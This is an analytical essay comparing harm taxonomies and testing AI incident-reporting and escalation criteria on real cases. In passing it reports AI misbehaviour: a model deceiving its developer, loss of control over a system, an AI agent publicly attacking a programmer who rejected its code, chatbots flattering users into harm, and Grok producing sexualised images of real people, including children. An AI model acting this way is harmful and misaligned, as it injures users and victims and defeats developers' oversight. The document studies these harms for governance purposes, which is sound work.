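People who agree on a heading may also disagree about what belongs under it. *Current issues and challenges in the definition and operationalization of child maltreatment*, the literature review that preceded the Delphi study, describes a survey of 538 American professionals in the field. They looked at 18 examples that experts had chosen to represent the subtypes of psychological maltreatment. Only four of the examples were considered definitely psychological maltreatment by a majority. Only 39 percent of those invited replied, but people with little interest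 in the subject would probably not have recognised more of the examples.

The most important limit of the consensus is that it has no threshold. Any potential harm is enough, however mild, and so is a single lapse. One panellist wrote that a parent who mildly spanks a child is still maltreating the child. The literature review points out that agencies usually can't work with such a wide definition because they lack the staff to respond to every mild or isolated incident. This definition is meant for research, which a wide definition can suit, but a researcher would still have to decide how likely harm must be, because turning away from a toddler in the bath for ten seconds and leaving the house for five hours both create some potential for harm.

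When the study came out, nobody had tested the definition on real cases. Cowley and colleagues suggested testing it in Barnahus centres, where doctors, police and child-protection staff handle cases together. Trials of the US Air Force's criteria for emotional abuse had already compared decisions made on bases with those of expert reviewers, and found agreement (kappa) of 0.89 and 0.73. Asking experts what they think of a definition is quicker than asking them to use it, but it can't show how much their decisions would differ.

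### The OECD's incidents and hazards

In 2024, the OECD proposed distinguishing AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could cause harm. It wanted the definitions to work across borders but left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover. Two countries could therefore adopt both terms and still set very different thresholds.

The OECD's terms "incident" and "hazard" are still useful because they reveal differences that legal terms can hide. The EU's "serious incident" is an incident in the OECD's sense, but California's "critical safety incident" can be a hazard, such as when a model deceives its developer but nobody is hurt. A combined count of incidents from both jurisdictions would therefore mix events that caused harm with events that only could have led to it.

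In 2025 the OECD followed the definitions with a common framework for what an incident report should describe. Agreement on what to record may be more valuable than agreement on labels. Like a detailed record of the toddler's evening, an AI incident report that states who was hurt, how badly and by what kind of system could be useful to people with different thresholds for what counts as harm. The benefit depends on companies and authorities filling in the same fields completely.

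### Collecting existing lists of AI risks

A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead collected existing lists of AI risks. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases, followed up references, and asked the writers of the lists they had found to suggest more. They then copied each risk into a database as its source had presented it.

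Sorting the entries was harder because some lists described how risks arise, with entries such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others named particular problems, such as misuse or poor training data. Neither kind of list mapped onto the other, so the researchers made two schemes. They based each scheme on the existing classification that fitted best and changed it whenever a risk did not fit.

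The causal scheme covers whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. The domain scheme has seven groups, from discrimination and toxicity to failures of AI systems, divided into 24 narrower ones. The causal scheme would class the attack on the hospital with AI-written code as intentional, caused by a human and arising after release, and the domain scheme would put it under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

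The original lists in the database overlap little. On average, each covered eight of the 24 narrower groups, and the broadest covered 19. The welfare of AI systems appeared in 3 percent of the lists, while unfair discrimination appeared in 63 percent. Slattery and colleagues also found that lists could use the same term, such as "privacy", for different things, so comparing headings alone would overstate the agreement.

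Many of the lists were also vague. The researchers did not guess at what a source had left out, so they could not classify 31 percent of the risks as intentional or unintentional. For 20 percent, the cause was either unclear or something other than a human or an AI system. People who write definitions of maltreatment disagree about whether intent should matter, but they usually take a position on it.

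The MIT AI Risk Repository opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 lists, and its fourth version, in December 2025, had more than 1,700 (*Repository Update*, 2025). These come from 74 lists, according to the project's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number of risks as 1,725.

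The figure of 1,700 counts entries in lists, and the number of distinct risks must be much smaller. If 40 lists mention disinformation, it can be counted 40 times or more. The figure is useful to researchers who want to know what people write about, but a newspaper would be wrong to report it as 1,700 ways for AI to go wrong.

The MIT categories can be useful as a crosswalk even if nobody adopts them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how CSET and MIT researchers mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents onto shared taxonomies of risks, industries and other features. Readers can use the map to find documents that address the same risk in different words. Like other crosswalks, it doesn't show how much harm a law requires before it applies.

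### A taxonomy written by volunteers

The organisers of AIAAIC, the public repository of AI incidents and controversies, wanted categories that people outside government and industry could understand. In June 2023 they began recruiting volunteers through an open call. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report that more than 25 people joined, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists. The group met at least every two weeks and decided by "rough consensus", a practice it took from the engineers who set internet standards.

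The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed existing taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft. The resulting taxonomy sorts 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. When the group compared these types with eight other taxonomies, it found psychological harm in seven of them, but reputational harm and environmental harm in only three each.

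Two of the group's rules deal with problems that had troubled earlier coders. Coders can record several harms for one incident, so they wouldn't have to choose just one for the student with the bag of crisps. The attack on the hospital could appear under physical harm, for the patient, and under financial and business harm, for the hospital. Coders also mark each harm as actual or potential, and may call it actual only if the published reports explicitly state that it happened.

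The volunteers, unlike the European panel, tried out their categories while developing them. From February to April 2024 they made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. A purpose-built tool calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group rewrote definitions that had produced conflicting annotations. This is a sensible way to find bad definitions, but Abercrombie and colleagues note that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy.

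*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 harms in 11 categories and checks each category against 11 ethical theories, from utilitarianism to natural law. It reports a "strong" or "moderate" consensus for every category. But this consensus is among theories, based on the paper's codes for how each theory applies to each harm, and doesn't show that any two people would sort an incident in the same way. The taxonomy lists fraud under both harms to companies and the economy and harms to individuals, so someone classifying a case of fraud would have to choose between the two or use both.

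### How machine-readable vocabularies translate between lists

Most of these taxonomies exist only as text or spreadsheets, so a person has to work out which headings correspond. Golpayegani and colleagues developed two vocabularies that let a computer do part of this work. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) contains 56 general concepts, such as "purpose", "risk source" and "impact", and the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes for using AI. The terms have permanent web addresses, and those taken from a law or a standard are listed with their source.

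Uber used facial recognition to check that the person driving was the registered driver, and ended a driver's contract if the system failed to recognise them twice in a row. People reported these failures especially among drivers from ethnic minorities and vulnerable groups. One database might file the case under discrimination and another under employment, and a crosswalk would link the two categories.

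An AIRO record instead describes the system by facts such as its domain, purpose and capability, who uses it and who is subject to it. A computer can compare these five facts with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for decisions about working relationships. The regulator doesn't need to know which heading the record was filed under in the database. If another country writes its own list, somebody has to turn it into rules once, and the computer can then apply them to every existing record.

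The method can also place a case under two headings without changing its record. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence is likely to be attacked again, and the estimate affects whether she gets protection. Golpayegani and colleagues think the AI Act could treat this both as assessing who may become a victim of crime and as deciding who qualifies for an essential public service.

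AIRO also separates an event's consequence from its impact on people. For the hospital, the consequence would be staff losing access to their systems, and the impact would be the patient's death. A usage policy on hacking could refer to the consequence, and a law on deaths could refer to the impact.

The researchers developed the vocabularies alongside the AI Act, which went through seven published versions between April 2021 and July 2024. The general concepts hardly changed, but the specific terms did, so the researchers separated the two. When legislators dropped a use from the high-risk list, VAIR usually kept the term. Old records therefore keep their meaning and new rules can be applied to them, which partly addresses the worry that revising categories makes figures incomparable from one year to the next.

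Translation has limits, though. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The international standard on risk vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Linking the terms could not make these definitions the same, so Golpayegani and colleagues wrote a third for AIRO. AIRO can record severity and likelihood, but it doesn't set a threshold for severity. The researchers also left out the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the rules most relevant to the hospital attack.

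So far the users are mainly researchers. The team reviewed 63 works citing AIRO and found that 22 had reused it, including work by IBM. A research group at Nokia Bell Labs has adopted the five-fact description of high-risk systems. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has accepted concepts from both vocabularies into a larger one for data protection. The team had found only two studies that used AIRO through this larger vocabulary.

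### Whether a complete list is a "fool's errand"

The best-known objection to all this work is in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), which argues that compiling "a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time is a fool's errand" because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. The advisory body repeated the remark in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

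Abercrombie and colleagues quote the phrase and reply that a clear taxonomy of harms is difficult but worthwhile, "indeed necessary". The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. The advisory body objected to a list that is complete and permanent, while the volunteers expect to add harms as the technology changes and consider flexibility a requirement. In its interim report, the advisory body also calls on governments and others to "identify, classify, and address AI risks", which is hard without some kind of list.

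The advisory body also wrote a list of risks. It preferred to organise them by who or what is vulnerable, arguing that this directs attention to the people at risk and to whoever should be accountable. The interim report has six headings: individuals, groups, society, economy, ecosystems, and values and norms. The members then merged some and moved others, leaving four in the final report. Their list needed revising within about a year, which supports their point about permanence but also shows that a list can survive revision.

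Organising harms by victim helps people notice groups missing from a technical list, such as children, but it is less suitable for counting incidents. The final report lists "nudging" three times under individuals, as a threat to dignity, to health and to freedom of expression. If an app manipulates a teenager into spending more time on it, someone counting incidents would need a further rule to avoid recording the case three times.

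The Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues supports both sides. It found harms with no category in the MIT scheme, such as grief at losing an AI companion, so even a list compiled from dozens of others was incomplete. But the researchers could identify the gap only because they had a list to compare the posts with. The stronger objection to a maintained list is the amount of work it takes. Abercrombie and colleagues had used hundreds of hours of volunteers' time and doubted whether they could continue at that rate. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, still listed the December 2025 version as its latest.

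The advisory body counted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, across four standards organisations. It found no agreed definitions among them for common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. It recommended an exchange in which standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions. Recording that two organisations define "safety" differently is easier than persuading either to change its definition.

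### Who took part and who has to comply

The table compares how each group worked and what it settled.

| Attempt | Who decided | What they settled | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Delphi study | 70 experts, most of them academics | A definition, and categories for neglect and psychological maltreatment | Any potential harm |
| OECD definitions | An intergovernmental organisation | Two terms, divided by whether harm has happened | Left to each jurisdiction |
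| MIT repository | One research team, with suggestions from other experts | Two schemes for sorting existing lists | None |
| AIAAIC taxonomy | More than 25 volunteers | Nine types of harm and 69 specific harms | None, but coders mark harms as actual or potential |
| AIRO and VAIR | Four researchers, then a W3C community group | Terms and the relations between them | None, but records can include severity |

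All five attempts settled words or categories, but none set a minimum level of harm above the mere possibility of harm. Thresholds are probably harder to agree on because they determine who has to act. A lower threshold gives agencies more cases and companies more reporting duties, while adding a heading to a list creates much less work. The groups also didn't need to agree on a threshold, because nobody had to use what they produced. The US Air Force, which could order its staff to use its definitions, did set one.

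Standards agencies have more influence than volunteers, but their documents do not necessarily classify harms. In 2021 the US standards agency, NIST, drafted a taxonomy of AI risk to encourage agreement on terms. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the draft is divided into technical attributes, socio-technical attributes, and principles that contribute to trustworthiness. These are qualities a system should have. The draft could help a hospital decide whether to trust an AI product, but it has no obvious category for a patient's death caused by that product.

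In Europe, common terms could gain legal weight through the technical standards meant to fill in the details of the AI Act. The European standards bodies have missed the deadline for these standards, and the full list was still unpublished when Golpayegani and colleagues wrote in 2026. Golpayegani and colleagues warn that the terms in the standards may not fully match those in the Act.

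## Testing AI reporting rules on real incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, went further than these groups by setting thresholds for when an AI incident calls for an international response and applying them to ten real incidents. To develop these criteria, they compared the EU's and California's reporting rules with incident systems in other fields, such as public health, aviation and banking.

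### Eight criteria and ten incidents

An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** If AI did not help cause the incident, the assessor discards it. Uncertain cases stay open while someone gathers evidence.
2. **Scope.** Some laws exclude fields such as defence, but this framework excludes none.
3. **Immediate danger.** Three things lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system.
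4. **Pattern.** If the incident has the same root cause as another recent one, the assessor groups them and adds up their harms. "Recent" means within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the kind of cause.
5. **Severity.** The assessor sorts the harm into categories, such as physical harm, privacy and civil rights, and rates each on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) in any one category leads to escalation.
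6. **Spread across borders.** Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So can harm that is still spreading, if stopping it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible.
7. **Irreversible harm.** The assessor escalates a contained incident if its permanent damage has consequences for other countries.
8. **Near misses.** If severe harm was narrowly avoided and the same failure could affect other systems, the assessor issues an alert.

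Escalation calls for an international response, while an alert only passes on a warning or offers support. The assessor discards an incident that meets none of the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues chose incidents that covered several types of risk and included difficult cases. They applied the criteria to each incident and noted where the answer was unclear or data were missing. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

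| Incident | Outcome | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalated | Level 4 severity |
| Users made sexualised images of real people with Grok | Escalated | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalated | Irreversible harm spreading across borders |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalated | Level 4 to 5 severity |
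| A linked Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalated | Level 4 to 5 severity |
| A platform for AI agents exposed about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discarded | No confirmed role for AI |
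| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discarded | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discarded | AI did not cause the attack |

The written criteria don't justify discarding two of the three cases that Gomez and colleagues discarded. They discarded the military case because it was military, although the framework excludes no field and they estimated the case's severity at Level 5. Under the written rules, they would have escalated six incidents instead of five. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI, so the first criterion would have kept it open.

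### The images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photos. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly.

Gomez and colleagues give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) attributes the same figure to the researcher Genevieve Oh, but as her average for a single day, so the true peak was probably higher. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two counts over longer periods, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Both imply a higher hourly average than Oh's.

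| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | One day in early January | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | Nine days | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 11 days | Just over 3 million | 11,400 |

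One such image rates Level 2 or 3 on the framework's scale, however distressing it is for the person in it. It usually harms one person in one country, so an assessor who looked at it alone would probably not escalate it. An assessor who grouped the images would see a case with a huge number of victims and investigations by regulators in 12 jurisdictions.

Record keepers do not always group such cases in the same way. A single entry in the OECD's monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers around 3 million images. At least one other entry, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), covers the same affair and describes the harm as ongoing.

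Grouping should matter less for images of children, because a single sexual image of a child can be a serious crime. The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total. But the severity scale does not adjust for who the victim is, so Gomez and colleagues had to rate these images the same as images of adults. They recommend raising the severity when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable.

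### Psychological harm from chatbots

Unlike the Grok case, psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning, although Gomez and colleagues cite reports of hospitalisations and deaths. They call ongoing harm like this, with no single event to report, a "standing condition".

In a typical case, a chatbot might agree with a user who believes that strangers are following him. It is hard to show that he would have been well without the chatbot, and most such conversations lead to no recorded injury, so an assessor who looked at only one would probably discard it. The cases look far more serious as a group because the same tendency to flatter and agree with users appears in several companies' models, which hundreds of millions of people use.

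Gomez and colleagues take their estimate of the problem's scale from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They report that about 0.07 percent of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. However, OpenAI's 0.07 percent covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI separately reports that 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

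OpenAI says these groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, the first two would together include between 1.2 million and about 1.8 million people, at least twice the number Gomez and colleagues give.

None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone with psychosis may show signs of it in a conversation even if the chatbot responds well, and some people would have been ill without using it. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for patterns of interaction that produce harm more often than a normal baseline. This would give better evidence of cause than arguing over individual conversations.

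### How severe the grouped cases were

The paper is inconsistent about how severe these two cases were. In one passage, the Grok case meets the severity criterion once the images are grouped, and in another the combined severity is Level 4 to 5. Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues write that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category. Their case-by-case record lists Grok at a combined Level 3 and the chatbot case at a combined Level 4, but lists both as escalated under the sixth criterion, spread across borders. At Level 4, the chatbot case should have been escalated under an earlier criterion.

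These statements can't all be right. For Grok, the case-by-case record fits the rules best. The images caused Level 3 harm in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine several Level 3 ratings into a Level 4. The case therefore went to the sixth criterion, where confirmed harm in two countries is enough. On this reading, grouping mattered because it brought together harm in many countries, not because it raised the severity.

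The score for chatbots probably depends on whether the reported deaths count. The record cites deaths and hospitalisations to support Level 4, while the passage that gives Level 3 is mainly about distress and emotional dependence, which the scale's descriptions of Level 4 do not cover. Gomez and colleagues conclude in that passage that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

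The sixth criterion is a poor substitute because it has no minimum severity. If a chatbot insulted one user in France and another in Spain, the rule as written would call for an international response. The criterion may also be hard to apply to serious cases. Most of the confirmed psychological harm was reported in the US, and Gomez and colleagues inferred from the models' worldwide use that it had spread to other countries.

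The test is also limited because Gomez and colleagues wrote the framework, chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, without independent raters. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. They gave the Grok case both a Level 3 and a Level 4 to 5 in the same paper, so separate teams could easily disagree too. The US Air Force's comparison with expert reviewers was stronger evidence.

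The choice of cases also limits the test. Most were already notorious, and none was a routine complaint, so the test provides little evidence about how often the rules would raise a false alarm. It also cannot show whether a company would have noticed or reported these incidents. Ten cases are still enough to find faults in the rules, such as a severity scale that does not fit psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend further exercises with policymakers, developers and members of the public. These would be more informative if several groups separately rated the same incidents, including some minor ones.

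### Four ways that rules miss harm

Gomez and colleagues blame four features of current reporting rules for missed harms:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but have no way to see what the thief does with them. Most of California's categories still require harm first.
- **Judging events one at a time.** Each of a million images can fall below the threshold. Financial firms in the EU, by contrast, have to add together related computer failures over six months.
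- **Using legal terms that are hard to test.** To report a breach of fundamental rights, a developer must work out which legal obligations apply and what a breach would look like in its data, possibly within days.
- **Treating ongoing harm as an event.** A standing condition has no date on which the deadline for a report could start.

The first of these is a good reason to require some early reports, but the framework doesn't fully solve the problem. Gomez and colleagues use the school shooting to show the danger of waiting, because OpenAI had flagged the user's violent conversations before the attack. But their own criteria exclude the case because AI did not cause the shooting. A separate duty to report dangerous users, like doctors' duty to report suspected child abuse, may be more suitable than a rule about AI incidents.

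Grouping would help with the second problem but make the fourth worse. If an assessor groups every harmful chatbot conversation into one case, the harm is always spreading across borders and the case is always escalated. Officials would soon stop paying attention to the escalations. If they decided to ignore the case instead, they could miss a sudden deterioration.

### Monitoring a rate instead of an event

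Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from banking. Banks lose money to fraud all the time, so they compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed limit, known as a tolerance, or rise unusually fast.

Suppose a company finds that 0.06 to 0.08 percent of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week. A regulator could require a report if the share exceeded 0.1 percent in any week, or stayed above 0.08 percent for a month. The regulator would then learn of an increase that no single conversation could reveal, and the company would not have to report every conversation.

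This would have worked well for Grok, because the surge in its images would have exceeded almost any tolerance. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

The choice of what to measure would still matter. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, found in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53 percent of a sample of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. If the share had been the same before the surge, an alarm based only on the share would not have gone off, even though the number of images rose 14-fold.

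A rate can also show whether a remedy is working, at least where someone measures it. By mid-January, the share on X had fallen below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But users could still make more explicit images on Grok's own app and website.

Tolerances are harder to set for psychological harm than for a bank's losses, which can eventually be counted, because a chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a user after the conversation. A tolerance set as a rate can also miss growth in the number of people affected. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07 percent, twice as many people would show these signs without triggering an alarm.

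The normal level may be too high. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that potentially harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. They could not tell why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. A company that set its baseline at the end of that period would treat the whole increase as normal.

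### Why companies need the same categories first

Gomez and colleagues argue that companies must agree on categories before anyone can set a tolerance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show why, since two of their rates are almost identical but measure different things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Users active in a given week | Conversations |
| What the rate measures | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | Severe potential for the chatbot to distort the user's view of reality |
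| Rate | 0.07% | 0.076% |
| Other rates | Possible suicidal planning, 0.15%; emotional attachment, 0.15% | Severe vulnerability in the user, about 0.33% |

If a user with psychosis tells a chatbot that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the chatbot disagrees and suggests that he see a doctor, he would count towards OpenAI's 0.07 percent. The conversation would not count towards Anthropic's 0.076 percent, because the chatbot did not distort anything. If a chatbot gave a healthy user invented information, the conversation could count towards Anthropic's figure, but the user would not count towards OpenAI's.

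If a regulator set a tolerance of 0.1 percent for "psychological harm", OpenAI and Anthropic could each comply by choosing which category to report. OpenAI would be under the limit if it reported psychosis and mania, but over it if it reported suicidal planning. Anthropic would be under the limit if it reported distorted reality, but over it if it reported vulnerability.

Rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. Matching the two companies' categories would not make it possible to convert a rate per user into a rate per conversation, because some people have one conversation a week and others have dozens.

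Even with the same category and unit, a company could cross the limit by changing how it detects cases. Suppose five in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds four of them and wrongly flags three other people would give a rate of 0.07 percent. A more sensitive one that finds all five and wrongly flags six others would give 0.11 percent for the same users. OpenAI warns that its figures include false positives and that later figures may not be comparable. Changes in how agencies screen reports have likewise raised and lowered recorded child maltreatment.

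The companies also need to check that people would apply the categories consistently. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, which would be a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5 if half of the responses were desirable. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of their software's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a weak test, because software that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

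### A comparison with chronic neglect

Chronic neglect may be a closer parallel to a standing condition than bank fraud is, although Gomez and colleagues do not make this comparison. A caseworker may find a child in dirty clothes on one visit and an empty fridge on the next, and later learn of a missed hospital appointment. Each of these need not count as an incident of neglect on its own, but together, over two years, they could meet England's requirement that neglect be persistent.

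The framework's time limits can also separate related incidents. If an agency linked only reports made within 90 days of each other, a child whom a teacher reported every four months would look like a new case each time. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem with the Russian influence campaign, because evidence connecting some incidents emerged months or years later and the framework had no way to reopen them. A child's file can keep old reports together for as long as the agency holds it. AI incident records would need a similar way to add old cases to a group.

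But a case file works because all the reports in it concern one child. The conversations in a standing condition involve many strangers, most of whom may come to no harm, and someone has to decide which conversations belong together. A caseworker can also visit the child again to check for improvement, while a chatbot company may never hear from a user again.

A tolerance would make little sense for an individual child. No agency should leave a child in a neglectful home just because the neglect is no worse than last year. Likewise, a chatbot company that recognises that a user may be suicidal should respond to that user even if the overall rate of such cases is normal.
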